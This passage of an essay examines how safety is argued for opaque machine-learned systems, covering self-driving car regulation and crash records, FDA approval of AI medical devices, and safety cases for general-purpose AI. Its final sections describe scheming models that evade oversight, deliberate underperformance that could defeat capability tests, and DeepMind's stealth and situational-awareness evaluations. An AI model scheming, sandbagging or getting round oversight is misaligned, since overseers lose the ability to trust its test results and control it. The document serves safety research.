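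The guidance isn't final either. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date, so No. 185 could be in force for several weeks before the guidance for interpreting it is adopted.

### Do the rules ask for an explanation?

The rules for approving self-driving cars mostly do not require manufacturers to explain how a learned component reaches its outputs. Gardner (2026) points out in *UN automated driving regulation* that the rules are technology-neutral, so a manufacturer can use a neural network or hand-written code. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, lists the draft's main provisions, which cover driving performance, the car's interactions with its user, the manufacturer's management system, testing,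 the safety case and monitoring. None of these provisions requires such an explanation.

The closest thing to a required explanation is a proposal for the guidance, and it would apply only after a crash during testing. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause, explain it, and show that the final version of the car no longer has the problem. For a brake controller, the cause could be a missing term in the formula. For a pedestrian detector, the explanation might be only that the training images included too few people with bicycles, and the evidence of a fix would be that the retrained network passes a new test.

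The International Transport Forum recommended designing vehicle AI to explain how particular inputs led to particular decisions. Such explanations could help investigators a great deal, provided someone can show that they match what the network computes.

UN bodies have dealt with learned components mainly through rules about changing them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises guidance that manufacturers should validate AI systems before deployment, and that software updates should not significantly modify certified functions without recertification. A later UN paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained model as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again.

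In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a looser approach in which auditors would check how a company manages its data, training and model changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need to re-approve model updates, which would appeal to companies that change their software every few weeks. But the argument for safety would then rest on the company's process, so the auditors would need good evidence that this process catches bad updates.

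### Self-certification and UL 4600

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Sidley notes that American law requires those standards to be specific and objective. A safety case is hard to fit into that system because each manufacturer chooses its own argument. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations.

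States fill some of the gap. In California, for example, a company needs permits from the motor vehicle department to test and deploy driverless cars, and another from the utilities commission to charge passengers. NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes. It is now collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case among its possible chapters. For now, though, the American system depends heavily on what happens after the cars are on the road.

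The United States has a voluntary standard for safety cases, UL 4600, which the standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It covers autonomous products that operate without human supervision, and its main author was Philip Koopman, the critic of mileage arguments. The standard contains long lists of hazards, pitfalls and kinds of evidence that a safety case has to address, including ones specific to machine learning. It requires an independent assessment but sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. A team that has never thought about people in wheelchairs may find them on such a list, though the lists are limited by their authors' experience.

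The most useful part of UL 4600 for an opaque system may be the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Suppose the case claims that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000. The company samples recordings from its fleet, has people check them, and finds that the detector misses one in 2,000. The claim is false even though nobody has been hurt and the crash statistics look excellent, so the company has to repair either the car or the argument. An ordinary performance figure, such as average braking distance, is not a safety performance indicator unless some claim depends on it.

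The UN rules already require monitoring, and the European Commission has proposed adding leading indicators, which measure near misses and risky behaviour before a crash. It tested some candidates on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These results are promising, but the data come from SHRP2, an American study of human drivers, and a robotaxi that keeps a perfect following distance could still crash in ways that people rarely do.

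### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has by far the best-documented record of driving with nobody at the wheel. In 2025, the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a study by Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January 2025. The researchers compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles, and counted crashes whether or not the Waymo was at fault.

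They looked at three outcomes: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's rate was significantly lower for all three. Some of the results were:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with humans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or worse, all types | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Any reported injury, between vehicles at junctions | 96% | 87% to 99% |
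| Airbag deployment, between vehicles at junctions | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo. The confidence interval for serious injuries is wide because there were few of them, but even its lower end is a substantial improvement. Waymo updates the comparison on its website. By September 2025, it covered 127 million miles and showed about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

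This is strong evidence, much better than anything that existed when RAND did its calculations, but it is weak direct evidence about deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that RAND used, human drivers would kill about 1.4 people in 127 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 25% chance (e^(−1.4)) of driving that far without killing anyone. RAND's minimum was 275 million miles without a death.

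Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but an analyst who excludes such crashes must also exclude the equivalent ones for human drivers. If a fleet's record includes one death that counts, the distance it must drive to show that it matches the human rate rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

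The serious-injury results are indirect evidence about deaths, since serious-injury and fatal crashes have many of the same causes. I would bet that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers on the streets where they operate. This assumes that the crashes its cars still have are not unusually lethal, which the injury figures can't establish.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo analyzed its own safety record, but outsiders can partly check the analysis because the crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA and that anyone can download. Only the mileage comes from Waymo. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found two claims for bodily injury, where human drivers would have had about 26. Insurers have good reason to get such comparisons right, although this study isn't independent of Waymo either.

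Another complaint is that human crashes are undercounted, because people often don't tell the police about minor ones, whereas Waymo reports even trivial bumps. The researchers therefore raised the human injury rate, using a government estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. If that estimate is too high, Waymo looks better than it should. But such an error could hardly account for a reduction of 80 or 90%, and the airbag comparison doesn't use the adjustment.

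I find the choice of human more troubling, because the benchmark is an average that includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The UN standard is a competent and careful driver, so beating the average does not show that a car meets it. Waymo has tried to address this with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, this model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This is the right comparison, but it covers a small set of crashes from one part of Arizona, and the result depends on how well the simulation represents both drivers.

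The results apply to the places where Waymo drove, which were mostly city streets in mild climates. The researchers matched the human data to those streets, so the comparison is fair there, but it provides very little evidence of how Waymo would perform in a Minnesota winter.

### Failures behind a good average

In September 2023, Waymo's rival Cruise published a comparison in which its driverless cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. Within days, one of Cruise's cars was involved in a notorious accident.

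On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her, then stopped. Its software wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car. The car was designed to pull over after such a collision, and it did so with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over, the maneuver that failed, was supposed to make the car safe. It is a reasonable response to most minor collisions, and whoever specified it presumably had those in mind. In terms of a containment argument, the engineers had defined the safe state wrongly, and the car could not detect that this crash was an exception. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after this kind of crash.

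Cruise estimated that a similar accident could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles, so its chance of encountering the problem was between 5% and 40%. Studying the fleet's average performance would not have revealed the problem, but a hazard analysis might have, if someone had asked what happens when the car moves after hitting a person.

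Cruise also failed to properly tell officials about the dragging, and this second failure ended its robotaxi business. California suspended its permits, Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Monitoring in service depends on companies to report honestly, which is the best argument for auditing a company's safety management as well as its cars.

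Waymo's problem with school buses did not show up in the injury figures because it caused no known injuries during the period in question. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, a video showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus in Atlanta, and by late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars. Waymo updated its software and recalled more than 3,000 cars in December, but the district reported that violations continued after Waymo said it had made changes.

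Stopped school buses should be easy for a safety case to cover, because the rule against passing them is written down, the hazard is well known, and everybody wants to protect children. The difficulty was getting a largely learned system to follow the rule reliably. A safety performance indicator such as "illegal passes per thousand stopped buses" would have tested the claim that it did without waiting for an injury, and would also have shown whether the update worked.

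An earlier recall shows another weakness of averages. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, which had mispredicted how the towed truck would move. Waymo fixed the prediction and recalled 444 cars. If one human driver misjudges an odd-looking truck, the next will probably avoid it, but a fleet can repeat the mistake until somebody changes the code. For this reason, the European Commission has also proposed that manufacturers keep a recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet.

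### Cars driven by one large network

The car discussed so far has a learned detector and a separate controller that decides when to brake. Many developers are now moving to end-to-end driving, in which one large model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Japan's representatives told the UN working group in October 2026 that such systems may cope more flexibly with traffic and need fewer detailed maps. They also worried about limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility, and the difficulty of finding root causes after an accident.

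A pure end-to-end model makes a safety case harder mainly because it removes the boundaries between the parts of the driving system. Engineers can require a separate detector to report a person before the car is within 21 metres, and then test whether it does, but an end-to-end model may produce no report to test. If the car hits somebody, engineers may not be able to tell whether the model failed to detect the person or detected them and planned badly. A guard that checks the plan against a list of nearby objects needs another source for that list. Retraining can also change everything at once, so engineers can't assume that an update meant to improve lane changes hasn't affected braking.

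Dutch regulators have already faced this problem with driver assistance, where a human still supervises the car. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) explains that end-to-end systems may not meet all of the existing rules, partly because engineers sometimes can't bind them to specific limits and partly because traditional tests assume repeatable results. EU law allows an exemption if the manufacturer proves at least an equivalent level of safety. The approval at first covers only a specific territory, and the authority continues to monitor the system and assess how updates affect the exemption.

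The assessment includes a "driving behaviour exam", along with audits, track tests and proof of statistical relevance. The extra evidence is essential because a short driving test is informative for people only thanks to examiners' background knowledge about human drivers, and they have no such knowledge about a new network.

Developers have mostly responded by restoring some of the boundaries. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, Waymo describes a system that it trains end to end but still produces explicit intermediate outputs, such as objects and the layout of the road. A separate onboard layer checks the proposed path. In January 2026, Nvidia described a recognisably Simplex design for Mercedes cars, in which an end-to-end model runs alongside a more conventional one and an evaluator determines when to fall back on the conventional one.

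Both arrangements make testing easier and are clearly better than a network alone. How much they add to a safety case depends on how independent the extra parts are. If the model's list of objects comes from the same internal numbers as its driving decisions, one blind spot can affect both. A similar problem arises if an evaluator relies on the main model's confidence. Before outsiders could give either arrangement much credit, the developers would need to publish how often the main model and the extra part fail together in realistic and difficult cases.

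The UN rules don't yet settle how to assess end-to-end systems. Japan has proposed identifying the problems first and then deciding whether these systems need requirements of their own. GlobalAutoRegs lists the subject on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague that starts on 7 December 2026, and gives January 2029 as the working group's deadline for final amendments. Until then, a manufacturer can submit an end-to-end car under the same general requirements as any other, and the assessor will have to decide how much weight to give a good test record when there are no separate parts to inspect.

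## How machine-learned medical devices are approved

American car makers certify their own vehicles, but the makers of most diagnostic software need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell it. There are three main routes to market:

| Route | Devices it is for | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already on the market | The new device has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective |
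| De Novo | New types with low to moderate risk | Controls set by the FDA, such as required tests, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | High-risk types | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives that assurance for this particular device |

None of these routes requires the maker to explain how a learned component reaches its outputs. The maker describes the algorithm in general terms, runs a quality system and reports how the device performed in tests. The safety argument rests mostly on behavioural evidence, with some process evidence.

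Clearance by similarity is poorly suited to opaque systems. If a new bone screw has the same shape and steel as an old one, engineers have reason to expect it to bear the same load. But two neural networks that detect lung nodules may share only their purpose. They can get the same test score and miss nodules in different patients, so the older network's record in hospitals is weak evidence about the new one.

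Nearly all AI devices take the clearance route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 clearances among the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's public list, or 96%. The list had grown to 1,614 devices by 4 September 2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

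Few of these summaries describe prospective studies, in which researchers recruit patients and then measure how the device performs. In 2025, John Lin and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 53 of 691 devices, or 8%, had data from a prospective study, and six had data from a randomised trial. A 2024 count led by researchers at the University of North Carolina was higher, at 148 of 521, or 28%, probably because the two teams classified studies differently.

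### IDx-DR and its trial

The FDA can ask for much better evidence than that. In April 2018, it used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image as well. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to blood vessels that can blind people who have noticed no symptoms. Neural networks look for particular signs of damage, and another algorithm combines their findings, so engineers can test some intermediate outputs.

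Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and several colleagues published the trial in 2018. It worked like this:

1. The company fixed the software and set its thresholds in advance. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the device finds, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without it whom the device clears, had to exceed 82.5%.
2. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy.
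3. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after about four hours of training, and IDx-DR gave its result.
4. Professional photographers took more detailed images. Experts at a separate reading centre graded these without knowing what IDx-DR had decided.

Among the 819 people with usable results, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After adjusting for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%. Both exceeded the thresholds, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could still be below the 85% threshold.

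This is a good behavioural argument because the setting and the operators were realistic, the scoring was independent, and the software didn't change during the trial. But 25 of the 581 people whom IDx-DR cleared had the disease, or about one in 23. Missing pedestrians at that rate would be catastrophic for a self-driving car. The rate is easier to accept in eye screening because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye exam, and a patient with a negative result is supposed to be screened again in 12 months. The second screening helps less than it seems to, because the network may well miss the disease in the same eye again.

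The FDA also restricted the device's use to roughly the conditions of the trial. It authorised IDx-DR for people aged 22 and over, with one model of camera. Clinics shouldn't use it on pregnant patients, whose retinopathy can progress quickly, or on people with blurred vision, floaters or previous eye surgery. The device doesn't detect other eye diseases, so a patient with a negative result may still have one.

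### MASAI

The IDx-DR trial measured accuracy, not patient outcomes. The MASAI trial in Sweden came closer to measuring outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by Transpara, a neural network.

Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

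*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that with all the women included, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do.

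Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, since some would never have harmed anyone. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a woman has received a clear result. *The Lancet* published the final results in early 2026:

| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
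| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The upper end is just below 20%, the increase that the trial had to rule out for AI to count as no worse. The trial therefore shows that AI can replace much of the second reading without a large rise in missed cancers, but not yet that AI reduces them.

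Researchers could learn this without understanding how the network works, just as they could test lithium without understanding how it works. The result applies to a particular version of Transpara, used by Swedish radiologists in a programme with two readers. American mammograms usually get only one reader, so the software would have a different role there.

### When good results do not carry over

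Epic Systems, whose records software runs in many American hospitals, sold a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic supplied it as decision-support software, without FDA authorisation. In 2022, the FDA said in guidance that software predicting time-critical conditions such as sepsis is a medical device. It has since authorised sepsis tools from other companies, including, according to MedTech Dive, one from Bayesian Health in May 2026.

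Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported that it scored 0.63 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

The Epic model was a logistic regression, not a neural network. People can normally read this kind of model, but Epic kept the details private. Publishing the formula would have let hospitals look for problems.

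A later Michigan study suggests that a sepsis prediction model was relying on signs that doctors already suspected the disease. When researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. When they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, this fell to 53%, barely better than chance.

Accuracy can also change in a hospital that keeps the same software. When COVID-19 arrived, daily alerts from the Epic model rose by 43% across 24 American hospitals, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and Michigan's hospital switched the model off.

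Sometimes the network can't assess a patient because the images are too poor. When Google tested a retinopathy detector in clinics in Thailand, it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as ungradable, partly because nurses were taking photographs in rooms they couldn't darken. In the IDx-DR trial, about 4% of patients lacked usable images.

One response is to test the device again at every site. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, who reviewed the AMLAS method for healthcare in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022), interviewed a mammography company that does this and recalibrates its model if the results are poor. They found that this company and another both judged safety mostly by performance metrics. English health service standards require a clinical safety case, which should connect those metrics to what happens to patients. Laher and colleagues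 wanted that connection made explicit.

The largest drop in performance can come from how people use a device. In a randomised study from Oxford, 1,298 members of the British public read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

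Users often left out important symptoms and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the several the chatbot offered. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. A company has to watch people use the new model to establish that, because a medical exam can't show it.

### Approving changes in advance

Recalibrating a model for each hospital creates a new version each time, and so does retraining it on newer data. Under the usual rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. Since a law passed in 2022, makers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan instead. The FDA issued its current final guidance in August 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. A plan has three parts:

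1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining on images from a second type of camera.
2. A protocol for making it, including which data the maker will use, how it will test the new version, and the score that version must reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any version that follows it without asking again. A change outside the plan, such as adding a new disease, still needs a submission.

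Updates can matter a lot even when they look like improvements. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. Version 1.7, which the MASAI trial used, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave its top score to 93.5%. The two versions barely differed on interval cancers. A hospital that follows MASAI's reading rules with the newer version would probably do at least as well, but the trial didn't test that combination.

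The main objection to these plans is that they move trust from the FDA to the maker. The FDA reviews the planned test once, and the maker then runs it, scores it and decides whether the new version has passed.

A badly written plan could let weak versions through even if everyone is honest. Suppose a retrained model must detect disease in at least 85% of 200 diseased eyes. A model with a true sensitivity of 83% will pass about a quarter of the time, by luck. If the maker trains five such models and tests each on a fresh set of 200 diseased eyes, there is about a 77% chance that at least one passes. The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require the whole confidence interval to be above the threshold.

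With those precautions, the plans seem better than requiring a new submission for every update, which would give makers a reason to leave known faults unfixed. The plans also set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, which a general audit of the company's process would not guarantee. The FDA would still be in a stronger position if makers had to publish the score of every version they release.

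### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Most AI medical devices leave the final decision to a clinician, and their safety arguments count the clinician as a safeguard. This works only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong.

In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

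Suppose software is wrong on 5% of scans. If inexperienced radiologists correct 80% of its errors, as engineers might assume, 1% of scans will end up in the wrong category because of the software. If they correct only 20%, as in the experiment, 4% will. Wrong suggestions were unusually frequent in the experiment, and nobody's health depended on the answers, so radiologists in practice could correct a larger or smaller share of errors.

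Explanations may not help much. In another 2023 study, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the image behind its advice, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not significant.

Doctors who act as a safeguard against a device's errors can also become less skilled over time. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but it would be unwise to assume that doctors who rely on a detector stay as good at working without one.

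In MASAI, the results were good even though the radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks. The trial measured the combined performance of the radiologists and the software, which is the figure a safety case needs. Another option is to have radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, so that a wrong "all clear" from the software can't influence their reading. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, used this approach and sent a scan to a joint discussion if either the radiologists or the AI flagged it.

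### Limits on insulin doses

Software can enforce safety limits on a medical device. Automated insulin delivery systems read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust a pump. Most use conventional control software, with maximum delivery rates and a rule that cuts off insulin when glucose is heading too low. In a six-month trial of one system with 168 participants, those using it increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, while the control group stayed at 59%. Engineers could put similar limits on a learned controller.

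A fixed dose limit can't prevent every overdose, though. Suppose a patient's glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. Lowering it from 300 to 120 takes 3.6 units, so the limit has to allow that dose. But if the real level is already 120 and the sensor wrongly reads 300, the same dose could kill the patient. A useful guard has to take the patient's glucose level into account, and it normally gets that reading from the same sensor as the controller.

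This is a milder form of the pedestrian detector's problem. Glucose changes over minutes, so the system can give insulin gradually and check again, and the patient can do a finger-prick test that doesn't involve the sensor. Bad readings are still dangerous. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors could give falsely low readings, and reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected to the fault.

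### Devices built on language models

Accounts differ on whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses a language model. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not authorised any device with generative AI. But *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes UpDoc as the first cleared device with a language model that talks to patients.

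UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 as similar to an existing dose calculator, in a regulatory category named after a calculator for lung function. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, points out that the public record doesn't identify any language model. When UpDoc announced its product in June 2026, it wasn't clear whether this was the device in that record or a later one. If it was a later one, that might explain why the analysis's title refers to an LLM but the record doesn't.

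The design in UpDoc's record relies on containment for safety. One part of the software talks to the patient, and a separate part calculates the dose with fixed rules, using limits that the patient's clinician has set. UpDoc submitted no clinical testing. It has a change control plan, and Innolitics reports that any change under the plan must preserve the fixed dosing logic.

A language model in the conversational part therefore couldn't invent a dose, but it could pass on a wrong fact. If the patient says that their glucose is 115 and the software records 150, the rules will calculate the dose for 150. Reading the number back to the patient would catch many such errors, and engineers can measure how many.

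In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that do not follow fixed rules, such as software that drafts a diagnosis. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA accepts that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual method of testing a representative sample. The paper suggests assessing them somewhat as doctors are assessed, first with standard tests and then with clinical evidence, such as running the device silently alongside normal care. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the language model alone. It would require more evidence for devices that act with less supervision or could do more harm.

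A medical exam has the same weakness as a driving test, and the Oxford chatbots would have done very well on such an exam. The clinical stage is meant to catch what the exam misses, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how demanding the FDA makes it. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) criticizes the paper for a more basic problem, again a missing specification, because it doesn't explain how makers should write the design requirements that their pass marks come from.

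The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. It is already trying something similar on a small scale with its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. Selected American makers can offer devices for certain chronic conditions before authorisation if they collect data on how patients do and later apply in the normal way. Devices with the potential for serious risk are not eligible. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, and it isn't obvious that this is low-risk, since some callers will be severely depressed.

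The paper is still under discussion and is not guidance. The FDA took comments on it until 19 October. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers told the agency that device makers should be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, because they are best placed to evaluate them. The providers have a point, given how often clinicians accept wrong advice. But a maker can't tell from its own tests how a particular hospital's staff will use the device, so hospitals would still have to measure that and report what they find.

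## Safety cases for general-purpose AI

The makers of an insulin adviser can keep a language model away from the dose calculation because the device has only one job. A general-purpose model such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude may write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. It often works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Its uses aren't fixed, so its developers can't define an operating domain and list the hazards within it the way the pedestrian detector's engineers could.

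Developers can find out what a model can do only by testing it, because they cannot predict its abilities from its design. In one set of cybersecurity tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the twelve hardest challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

A general-purpose model may also respond to the fact that it is being tested. A language model may infer from its instructions that they are part of a test, whereas a pedestrian detector processes a dummy on a test track like any other object.

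### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four types. The paper focuses on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

| Type | Claim | Closest kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | Behavioural |
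| Control | The AI could not cause one while the existing safeguards are in place | Containment, supported by tests of the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause one but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended | Behavioural |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as reliable as human experts judge the system safe | Behavioural, about the advisers |

An inability argument has six premises:

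1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has listed the ways in which the AI or its users could cause a catastrophe.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that an AI that fails them couldn't carry out anything on the list.
3. The AI fails these tasks even after developers have trained it specifically to pass them.
4. That extra training would have brought out the ability if the AI had it.
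5. The AI will not gain the ability while it is in use.
6. The red team is roughly as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and the AI are.

The sixth premise is hard to support because users may outnumber the red team by millions, and they will build the model into software the team never imagined.

A control argument has the same structure, except that the red team also has to get past the safeguards. For a trustworthiness argument, developers test the AI's behaviour in many different situations and argue that it will stay the same in use. They have to deal with rare inputs the tests missed, and with the possibility that the AI is behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think ruling out that last possibility will probably take fundamental advances in research. Readings of a model's internals, of the kind Anthropic already uses,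 are an early attempt to do so.

Deference has the same difficulty, since developers would first need a trustworthiness argument for the AI adviser. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument, none of which is a process argument. They expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, trustworthiness and finally deference as AI becomes more capable.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

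In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a worked example of an inability argument. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company even if its goals were bad.

The argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth, at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out facts about the setting in which the model is running, and to use them.
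2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The first branch relies on comparing AI agents with employees. DeepMind considered the threat that a model might sabotage code, research or people's decisions. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from doing similar damage to their employers, so AI agents under at least as much oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

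The second branch relies on tests. In one of the eleven tests of situational awareness, a setting limits how much text the agent can write, and the agent must notice the limit and change the setting to finish its task. In one of the five tests of stealth, the agent handles customer support requests. It can work faster by breaking the company's rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them.

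Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the eleven situational awareness challenges and two of the five stealth challenges. On eight of the situational awareness challenges, it never succeeded in 50 attempts. On two stealth challenges, it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, similar to the human results.

By the 3/n rule, fifty failures with no successes are compatible with a success rate of up to 6%, and a model with that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred attempts. The tests therefore show that the model is unreliable at these tasks, not that it can't do them. The difference matters less for stealth tasks, because an overseer may catch the first failed attempt.

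The second branch has a backup, since lacking just one of the abilities would be enough, but a model that deliberately did badly could defeat both sets of tests at once. The first branch has no backup, so if a model can cause severe harm without one of these abilities, failing the tests no longer shows that it is safe.

### What the external reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) critically examines this argument. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that co-author Robin Bloomfield helped create. To counter the bias of people defending their own work, they tried to show that the system was not safe.

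DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply from the company. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses.

The reviewers first struggled to work out what the case covered. The headline claim rules out severe harm of any kind from a misaligned model, but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. The case does not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" might mean deployment within DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search and Android. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google had used the case to decide whether to release the model or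 had published it only as research.

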